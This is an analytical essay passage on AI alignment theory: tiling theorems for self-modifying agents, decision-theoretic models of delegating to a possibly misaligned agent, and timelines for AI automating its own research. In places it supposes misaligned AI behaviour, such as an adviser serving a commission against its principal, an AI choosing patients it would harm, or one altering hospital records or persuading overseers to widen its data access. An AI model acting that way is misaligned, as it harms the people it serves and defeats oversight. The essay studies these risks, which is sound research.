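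The effective version of a policy is the table that results once all its self-modifications have taken effect, with each one replaced by a look-alike. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think. Their first form of this assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Any tiling theorem needs a similar assumption, because otherwise a world could reward agents for rewriting themselves.

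UDT 1.1 is the version of the theory that chooses the whole table at once. Under Policy Fairness, an agent using it provably never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because the effective version of any such policy contains no self-modification and is just as good. Demski and colleagues weren't satisfied with this result, because a single calculation makes every choice and no part of the agent has to trust another.

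An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one entry in its policy at a time. It picks the response to its current observation that looks best from its starting beliefs, and it may be uncertain about what it does in other situations. This leaves room for it to trust its other choices, but it may fail to coordinate with them. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise.

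Let *q* be the agent's probability that it presses green on the other try. Green is then worth $10*q* and red is worth $5(1 − *q*), so it presses green only if *q* is above one third. If *q* is 0.2, it presses red, because red is worth $4 and green only $2. If it could press green on the first try and rewire itself to press green on the second, it would be sure of $10, so it has a strong reason to modify itself.

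Demski and colleagues first ruled out such traps with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it must look at least as good as the agent's own action in the same situation. Given this and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But then the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, an assumption Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable.

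### Trusting a choice without foreseeing it

Their main theorem has the agent reason about how it decides. Imagine a robot that sets out for a market at noon and will choose between a coast road and a hill road in the evening. At noon it could rewire itself to take the coast road. (The model has no clock, so noon and evening are just two different observations.) The theorem needs five assumptions:

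- **Limited Self-Modification:** a modification changes exactly one entry in the table. It can't change its own entry or force another modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire, given that the robot takes the coast road in the evening anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the robot is certain that it does whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it may not know what that will be.
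- **Action Coordination:** the robot is certain that the road that looks best in the evening, considered alone, is also part of the best combination of choices for noon and evening.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the robot may know its evening choice only as "the road in the best combination, whichever it is". It must expect at least as much from that as from the best combination described explicitly.

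The proof compares rewiring with the best ordinary choice at noon.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and then taking the coast road.
2. That is one combination of choices, so it is worth no more than the best combination.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than making the best choice at noon and then taking whichever road belongs to the best combination.
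4. By Action Coordination, that road is the one that will look best in the evening.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot was going to take that road anyway, so the total is just the value of its best ordinary choice at noon.

Rewiring is therefore never strictly better, and the robot can work this out without knowing which road it will take.

Most of the trust comes from an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the robot would rate the coast road at 80 and the hill road at 60. When it considers rewiring itself to take the coast road, it evaluates that definite choice at 80. When it considers leaving the choice open, it has to estimate the value of a conclusion it hasn't reached yet. If it estimates 75, rewiring looks better. The assumption excludes this case by requiring an estimate of at least 80. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your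 next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean requirement.

They also point out that the agent has to hold beliefs about its own expectations. Christiano and others had developed a way to do this without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible.

The theorem has two more limits that matter for safety. First, it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. An agent indifferent about a safeguard has no reason to remove it, but also no reason to resist if someone else wants it removed. Second, the robot has the same goal and starting beliefs at noon and in the evening, so the theorem doesn't cover a human trying to get her goals into a machine.

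An appendix proves a variant with simpler assumptions. In place of Action Coordination, it assumes that knowing what the agent does in one situation never changes what is best in another. This excludes many ordinary cases, such as when the robot's best road home depends on which market it went to at noon. Demski and colleagues preferred the main version.

An unreviewed working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the strongest assumption. The same proof shows that if the robot undervalues its open evening choice by at most ε, no modification can look better by more than ε. In the example, ε is 5. The note then uses the auction-based agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer to argue that, under further conditions on how a learning agent's choices in different situations are related, its error averages to zero in the long run.

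The step with ε is easy to check, and it makes the theorem less brittle. The claim about learning is less helpful for handovers, because an agent's average error can go to zero even if it never stops making serious mistakes. For example, an agent that made one on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 11 in the first 1,024 days. If the handover is permanent, one serious mistake could be enough to cause lasting harm.

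*Understanding Trust* proves its theorems about static agents, which makes it awkward evidence in the dispute with Wentworth. Nothing in the model learns, and the agent judges every action from the same starting beliefs. The paper studies delegation directly, as Demski had urged, but makes progress by leaving out much of what he had meant by dynamic agency.

### Actions that might damage the agent

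Demski followed this work with *Communication & Trust*, a paper for ILIAD 2025, a conference on the theory of alignment. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later computations.

This is closer to the position of a physical agent. A robot doesn't have a list of the actions that would alter it, and walking through a flooded room may damage its circuits even if it doesn't intend to change itself. Suppose that crossing the room is worth 100 if the robot's later decisions go normally and 40 if the water disrupts them, and that the robot puts the chance of disruption at 5 per cent. Crossing is then worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97, so the robot should take a dry route worth 98. A good theory of trust should let the robot work out when preserving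 its later decisions is worth such a detour, and when a disruption might improve them.

In working notes, Demski recalls that the idea of communication came from Garrabrant, who heard him speak at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate (abramdemski, 2025). Messages might help with coordination failures like the one with the two buttons, where each choice depends on a guess about the other. Demski's first informal proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts before he finished. He regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

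### What a limited reasoner would need

Demski and colleagues wanted to extend their theorem to agents that haven't worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Logical induction describes the beliefs of such an agent, but it fits badly with updateless choice. An updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because the inductor has done so little computation by then.

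They illustrate what they want instead with a variant of the predictor's bet on a coin toss. The coin now has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose the predictor considers only what the agent would do after exactly those tosses. If the chance of heads given the practice tosses is *h*, a plan to pay is worth

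$$100(1-h) - 10h$$

which is positive when *h* is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, *h* is 9/10 and the agent should plan to pay. After ten heads in ten, *h* is 11/12 and it should plan to refuse.

Suppose the predictor instead pays out with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Each percentage point of that chance brings the agent 50 cents on average and costs it at most 10 cents, so it should pay regardless of what it has seen. An updateless agent therefore acts on its evidence when the predictor takes the same evidence into account, and otherwise ignores it. Demski and colleagues would like a limited reasoner to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that terrible early beliefs would usually do little harm.

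Nobody yet knows how to arrange this. An agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without observing anything new, so it isn't clear what should count as an observation. One candidate is the agent's complete list of current beliefs. But a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that his proposal, with further constraints, will lead to a better tiling theorem, though they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic". Demski's earlier work on the problem with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues describe as not very good, and it did not produce a tiling theorem.

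Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. According to MATS, the learners in his current project do update on what they find, because this is slightly closer to what happens at AI companies. The theorems are still far from the practical advice he hopes for.

Wentworth's prediction has held up fairly well for useful results on agents that learn and then hand over. It is less clear that the order of work was the reason. The gaps that Demski and colleagues report are mostly about limited computation, and a theory of abstraction wouldn't obviously fill them.

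### Delegation as a single decision

Part of the delegation problem can be studied without learning or self-reference, though Wentworth and Demski did not stress this in 2019. Ordinary decision theory already has tools for analyzing a one-time decision about whether to let an adviser choose for you.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues asked in 2021 when a person should be willing to leave every decision to an agent that shares her values but may have different beliefs. They found that she must totally trust the agent. This means that for any quantity *X* and threshold *t*,

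$$E_{\text{her}}[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

so that if she learns that the agent expects at least *t*, she expects at least *t* as well. To see why she needs this, suppose she thinks that the projects an adviser values at more than $100 are worth only $90 on average. If the choice is between such a project and $100 in cash, the adviser will take the project and she would do better to decide for herself. The condition closely resembles the trust that a logical inductor has in its later beliefs, although Dorst and colleagues' person makes only one decision and learns nothing over time.

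*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows the agent's values to differ too, and lets the person be uncertain about them. It proves that leaving every decision to the agent then requires near-perfect alignment. If learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead the person to prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer that act as well. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough.

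Limited delegation requires much less. One of their examples concerns bets on rain, and a small change to it brings in misaligned values. A ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, so she would buy a ticket only for less than $50. Her agent will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent, and she considers both equally likely. She also thinks the agent is far too cautious, because she believes it always rains after a forecast of 60 and never after a forecast of 40. The change is that a ticket seller pays the agent a $10 commission on each ticket, which matters to the agent but not to Alice.

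Alice would refuse a ticket priced at $60. If the agent forecasts a 60 per cent chance of rain, it buys, because the ticket and the commission are together worth $70 to it. If it forecasts 40 per cent, they are worth only $50, so it refuses. Half the time Alice gains $40 and half the time she gains nothing, so delegating is worth $20 to her. At $45, the agent buys regardless of its forecast, but Alice would have bought anyway, so delegating makes no difference. With a $10 commission, she can leave every rain ticket to the agent, whatever the price, and never expect to do worse than she would alone.

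With a $20 commission, however, the agent would buy at $55 even after forecasting a 40 per cent chance of rain, and Alice would lose $5 on average on a ticket she would have refused. Even the $10 commission causes losses on other bets. If the tickets paid $100 when a fair coin landed heads, the agent would know no more than Alice, but it would still buy them at $55 to earn the commission. So Alice can sensibly delegate bets on rain to an agent that she shouldn't trust with bets in general.

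Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the decisions it can access. Suppose Alice will get one of three boxes, all equally likely, and may open it or leave it shut. Opening them is worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and leaving a box shut is worth 0. She would leave the last one shut, so she expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also get two other boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. If all five are equally likely, he expects (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. After paying him a fee of 1, Alice would still expect 0.9 from delegating. Greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate, if it gives the agent harmful options that Alice lacks, such as sophisticated ways to manipulate people.

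Alignment must be near-perfect because the agent must never make a choice that leaves the person even slightly worse off in expectation. Wentworth's bound on the loss from using a good proxy suggests that someone who could accept small losses could also accept small differences in values. Still, giving an AI system permanent and general control is much closer to universal delegation than to letting it buy rain tickets. Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

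These models support Wentworth's view that single decisions are worth studying, but they don't support putting off the study of delegation, because they are models of delegation. They also assume that the person and the agent describe the possible outcomes in the same terms, even though they may want different things. Wentworth's theory of abstraction is meant to provide those shared terms.

### Limits on an AI of unknown alignment

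Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system will help her or try to do the opposite of what she wants. In their example, a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500, and the designer doesn't know which patients it would help. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer can fix how many patients the AI treats and limit how informative its data are.

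If she gives it unlimited data and has it treat 400 people, an aligned AI might find all 400 whom the treatment helps. A misaligned one might treat 400 of those it harms. Suppose she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. Her result is then

$$\tfrac{5}{8}(-400) + \tfrac{3}{8}(400) = -100$$

so she would do better to treat nobody.

Now suppose she limits the data so that in any group the AI can pick out, the treatment helps at least a third of the patients, and she has the AI treat only 150. In the best case the treatment helps all 150. In the worst case it helps 50 and harms 100, for a total of −50. Her weighted result is (5/8)(−50) + (3/8)(150) = 25, so using the AI is now worthwhile, even though she knows no more about its goals than before. Her limits prevent a misaligned AI from finding patients whom the treatment is certain to harm, but still let an aligned one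 find patients whom it is certain to help.

When there are several groups of patients, Fudenberg and Liang find that she should rely on the AI first for the group where she is least sure what to do. Suppose the treatment helps 4 in 9 young adults, 7 in 10 middle-aged people and 1 in 10 of the oldest patients. As she gives more weight to the worst case, she should stop using the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle-aged and last for the young. Not treating the oldest patients is already a good rule, so the AI can improve her decisions less for that group.

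In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a similar problem in which an adviser may be misaligned. Their decision-maker limits how far any advice can move her. If her limits were 20 and 80 per cent, for example, she would treat a report of 95 per cent as 80 per cent. They also work out how likely the adviser's alignment must be before having an adviser helps at all.

People can use these safeguards without understanding how the AI reasons or predicting what it will choose, as long as the limits stay in place. A hospital can count how many patients the AI treats, but the model would no longer apply if the AI could change the records or persuade the hospital to give it more data.

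## How time and the number of researchers bear on the order

Anyone who puts off work on delegation assumes there will be time for it later. Wentworth's order requires enough years to do two pieces of research one after the other. Whether there are enough depends on how fast AI advances and how many people do the research.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long either theory would take, so the figures below are only an illustration. Suppose a team needs six years for a theory of abstraction and then three more for a theory of delegation. If AI systems start to build their own successors in ten years, the team finishes with a year to spare. If the systems start in five, the team hasn't begun work on delegation.

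Whether the team chose the wrong order depends on how long delegation would have taken without the theory of abstraction. If it would have taken three years anyway, the team should have done it first, and would have finished even with only five years available. If it would have taken twelve, the team was right to wait, because developing both theories took only nine. Waiting produces a theory of delegation sooner only if the theory of abstraction saves more than the six years it takes to develop. Wentworth's prediction that direct work wouldn't get far implies a very large saving.

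A second group could work directly on delegation from the start, which would take it twelve years on its own. After six years, when it is halfway done, the theory of abstraction becomes available and makes the rest of its work four times as fast, so the remaining half takes a year and a half instead of six years. The group finishes after seven and a half years, compared with nine for the single team. This assumes that all of its early work is still useful. If it has to throw everything away, it finishes after nine years, the same as the single team.

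The gain comes from the extra people. If the original team splits in two and each half works at half the speed, abstraction takes twelve years. By then delegation is half done, and the reunited team needs another year and a half to finish it, for a total of thirteen and a half years. Splitting does less harm when people aren't interchangeable, for instance if those good at delegation would have added little to the work on abstraction.

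With five years available, the only version that succeeds is the one in which delegation by itself takes three years. In the others, the outcome depends on how much an unfinished theory is worth.

### Wentworth's timelines

In *The Plan*, written in 2021, Wentworth's median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was ten to fifteen years away. He gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time, and wrote that he would not change strategy much unless the remaining time fell to around 18 to 24 months.

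He chose that range because he would allow himself that long to put together the best system he could from whatever people understood by then. He expected this to take less than a year, and the rest was a safety margin. Until that point, he thought, even partial progress in understanding would be worth far more than anything else he could do. He compared people who try to improve alignment by trial and error with engineers who hope to reach the moon by making gliders fly further.

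Wentworth doesn't need to complete both theories, since he could stop at any time and use what he had. But that might not include anything about delegation. If he had learned in 2021 that AGI was two years away, he would probably have spent a few more months on algorithms for extracting abstractions and then mostly applied them to interpretability. His order therefore leaves out delegation if time runs short. That might be acceptable if people could choose a system's goal by reading its concepts and the system never redesigned itself. If it did redesign itself, they would have no theory of whether its goal would stay the same.

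He also expected to have a workable paradigm within about five years, with a general idea of which questions to ask and which tools to use. He had hoped the whole field would reach that stage, after which progress would speed up. By *The Plan − 2024 Update* he had largely given up on this and put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. He and Lorell now expected to do more of the work themselves.

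Wentworth and Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would need to be roughly three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Taken literally, ten years of work at the higher rate would take thirty to forty years at their 2024 rate. Wentworth still thought the increase was plausible. He estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and he hoped for a similar gain from testing the theory on practical products.

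Their main attempt at such a product was an image editor, on which they spent three to four months. It was meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. It didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure because they had taken the quickest and crudest option at every step. Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake, though he told a commenter that getting from theory to practice had been about as hard as he expected.

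His timelines had also split in two, depending on whether "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 would soon lead to AI that could broadly improve itself without human help. He guessed that they wouldn't, in which case AGI was about ten years off and a slump in AI was likely within a year or so. If he was wrong, he expected such systems in two to three years, and thought any good outcome would then probably require people to leave much of alignment research to AI.

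The slump hadn't come by the autumn of 2026, which is some evidence for the shorter estimate. On that estimate, AI would begin to improve itself unaided between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so by the middle of 2026 at most 18 months would have remained. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update* Wentworth planned to keep working on foundations until "very late in the game". He accepted that with little time left, AI would have to do some of the research, but he expected human understanding to remain the main limit, because people would have to tell real progress from "slop", work that looks good but isn't.

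Staying on foundations fits his 2021 rule if he still thinks the longer estimate is more likely. If he doesn't, he has in effect made the rule stricter, because he now sees understanding as the scarce resource even when AI does much of the work. One commenter doubted that his progress matched how close he had seemed to think he was in 2024.

### Demski's timelines

Demski expects powerful AI sooner than Wentworth did in 2024. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue with Demski, Tsvi says Demski gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI capable of rapid, open-ended self-improvement would arrive by 2029, and elsewhere puts Demski's figure at 60 per cent by 2030.

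Demski admitted that his estimate had depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after conversations with Tsvi or Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after talking to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He had come to favour the shorter estimate partly because AI companies had twice changed their methods when the old ones seemed likely to stop producing improvements. They added training on human judgements of a model's answers, and later trained models to reason through problems whose answers a computer can check. He was also persuaded that language models don't have to improve at everything, because if they keep getting better at the skills that speed up AI research, the other skills can catch up later.

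Tsvi thought general intelligence probably required several deep ideas that nobody had come up with yet. Most researchers never have an idea of that kind, so giving them ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 per cent.

Demski's choice of work seems to fit badly with his short timelines. In *Seeking Collaborators* he expected practical advice from tiling to be a long way off, and partly blamed short timelines for the lack of people working on it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the theory is needed by 2030, a programme that takes nine years will probably finish too late.

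His forecast for the years after 2030 makes the choice more reasonable. He expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply then, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the current rate. If nothing drastic has happened by 2030, there may be much more time, and a slow theory could still be useful. Tsvi argues more broadly that people working to reduce the risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. But that argument supports slow theoretical work in general, including Wentworth's as much as Demski's.

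Demski also pointed out that people who build AI can fail and try again, whereas the first problem that safety researchers miss in a superintelligent system could kill everyone. Wentworth expects each gain in understanding to help when time runs out, but if Demski is right, a partial theory of delegation might help very little unless it covers the problem that comes up first.

### AI systems that do AI research

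The most important date for delegation is when AI systems begin to build their successors without people closely checking the work. Companies have published some relevant measurements and targets, but none gives that date.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* examined the company's figure of 3.1 workdays of research by agents. That figure reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, but not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing.

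Anthropic reported the same month that its AI system, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not fully independent.

In June, Anthropic had described three ways the trend might continue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress might stall, which Anthropic considered unlikely. AI might make research far more efficient while people still directed it, so that a company of a hundred could do the work of ten thousand or more. Or AI systems might take over their own improvement entirely. Anthropic thought it was on the second path, where the speed of human code review had already become its main limit.

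That limit is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that nobody can speed up caps the speed of the whole job. If AI does its share of a research project instantly and people take as long as before to do theirs, the project goes four times as fast when the human share is a quarter of the original work, but only twice as fast when it is half. To get their three- or fourfold increase from AI alone, Wentworth and Lorell would have to hand over between two thirds and three quarters of their work, even if AI did it instantly. Wentworth doubts that people can hand over the work of understanding, which may well be the larger part.

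Predictions about the full automation of AI research vary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he now believed AI systems would come to do all of AI research, a view he called reluctant because the consequences were so large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent, and warned that these guesses were unstable. It predicted the fastest progress on large programming tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check.

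People who would leave research on robust delegation to capable AI can take this as a sign that help is close. A system that can do a few days of well-defined research might already help check a proposed tiling proof or look for counterexamples. But these systems work best on questions that someone has already made precise, and much of the difficulty in robust delegation is finding the right question.

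Demski can read the same figures as evidence that the handover has begun. If AI leads a quarter of the research at a company that builds AI, the company is already relying on the AI's judgement about future systems, without a theory of when that is justified. Those who think no one will ever need such a theory can answer that both companies say people supervise the work. That answer depends on how long the supervision remains more than a formality as AI does more of the research and human review becomes the slowest part.

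When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, its March 2028 target was eighteen months away, at the bottom of the range Wentworth gave in 2021. That target is for a supervised researcher, not AGI, and OpenAI may miss it. But anyone who takes it seriously can't assume there are nine years to develop two theories in a row.

### Who has done the work, and who has paid for it

When Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* in 2019, both worked at MIRI. MIRI has since moved its main effort from mathematical research to policy and public communication about the dangers of AI. Neither Demski nor Wentworth has had a similar institution supporting his research programme in recent years.

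In late 2024 Demski looked for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He had no funding for the project and asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for small regular donations. He asked collaborators for ten hours a week from 11 January to 27 April, or about 150 hours each. Four people joined him, who together would have supplied about 600 hours, roughly a third of a full-time working year.

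Two of the four, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, though Demski had drafted the paper before the camp began. The group continued to meet weekly after the camp ended. Demski later obtained funding for 2025 and 2026 and has asked for donations towards 2027.

Demski now also mentors researchers at MATS. One page there lists him as an independent researcher and another as a research scientist at AFFINE. He looks for people good at both philosophy and mathematics, and he says a candidate's fit is roughly the product of the two skills. Familiarity with Wentworth's natural latents is useful but not required.

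Wentworth's programme has been about as small. By 2024 its core was Wentworth and Lorell. Wentworth had taught in the MATS programme about two years earlier. *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a dialogue on LessWrong, grew out of his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks to humanity's future, for money to continue his research on natural abstraction and perhaps to release products that would test it.

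There are so few researchers that the illustration's second group is mostly hypothetical, and one person switching programmes makes a large difference to both. Progress also depends heavily on what a few individuals are good at, so slow progress on tiling isn't strong evidence that the problem has to wait for a theory of abstraction.

Adding researchers might not speed up either programme in proportion. Demski has divided his project into several subgoals that people can treat as mathematics problems, but he says new tiling theorems need new ideas, which take philosophical skill. Twice as many researchers might finish the mathematics in half the time without making it much more likely that someone has the necessary ideas.

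### One researcher's choice and the field's

In 2019, Demski told Wentworth that he saw no mistake in Wentworth's working on abstraction. He was advising one person, and could still have thought that too few people worked on delegation. Wentworth, too, needed to show only that his own route was good, not that everyone should take it.

The field faces a different choice because it can support both approaches. If Wentworth's prediction is certainly right, money spent on direct work is wasted until the simpler theory exists. But if there is even a moderate chance that he is wrong, a field with hundreds of researchers has good reason to assign a few to delegation, since they might save years and their absence would barely affect other work. The same reasoning would justify supporting Wentworth's approach if most researchers worked on tiling.

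The commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* who preferred systems with a partly fixed way of learning largely agreed, and wanted several people to continue Demski's work. Someone choosing a career might reasonably pick whichever subject suits them, but a funder with money for one more researcher should also consider how many people already work on each.

A single researcher can also hedge to some extent. Besides his theoretical work, Demski pursues a line of research that MATS describes as more speculative but more near-term. If the theory of trust goes well, it should eventually produce advice for people who build AI. Demski is "guessing ahead", which means he tries to guess that advice and turns his guesses into ideas for machine-learning research on systems like today's. He wrote up some of these ideas in January 2026 and soon found someone interested in trying experiments.

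This gives Demski something to offer if there isn't time for the theory, much as Wentworth planned to apply whatever he understood about abstraction to interpretability. The guesses have less support than a theorem would, and an experiment on a current system can't show that an idea will still work when a much more capable successor takes over. But researchers can test the guesses now, and Demski might also learn from a failed guess which of his theory's assumptions to change.
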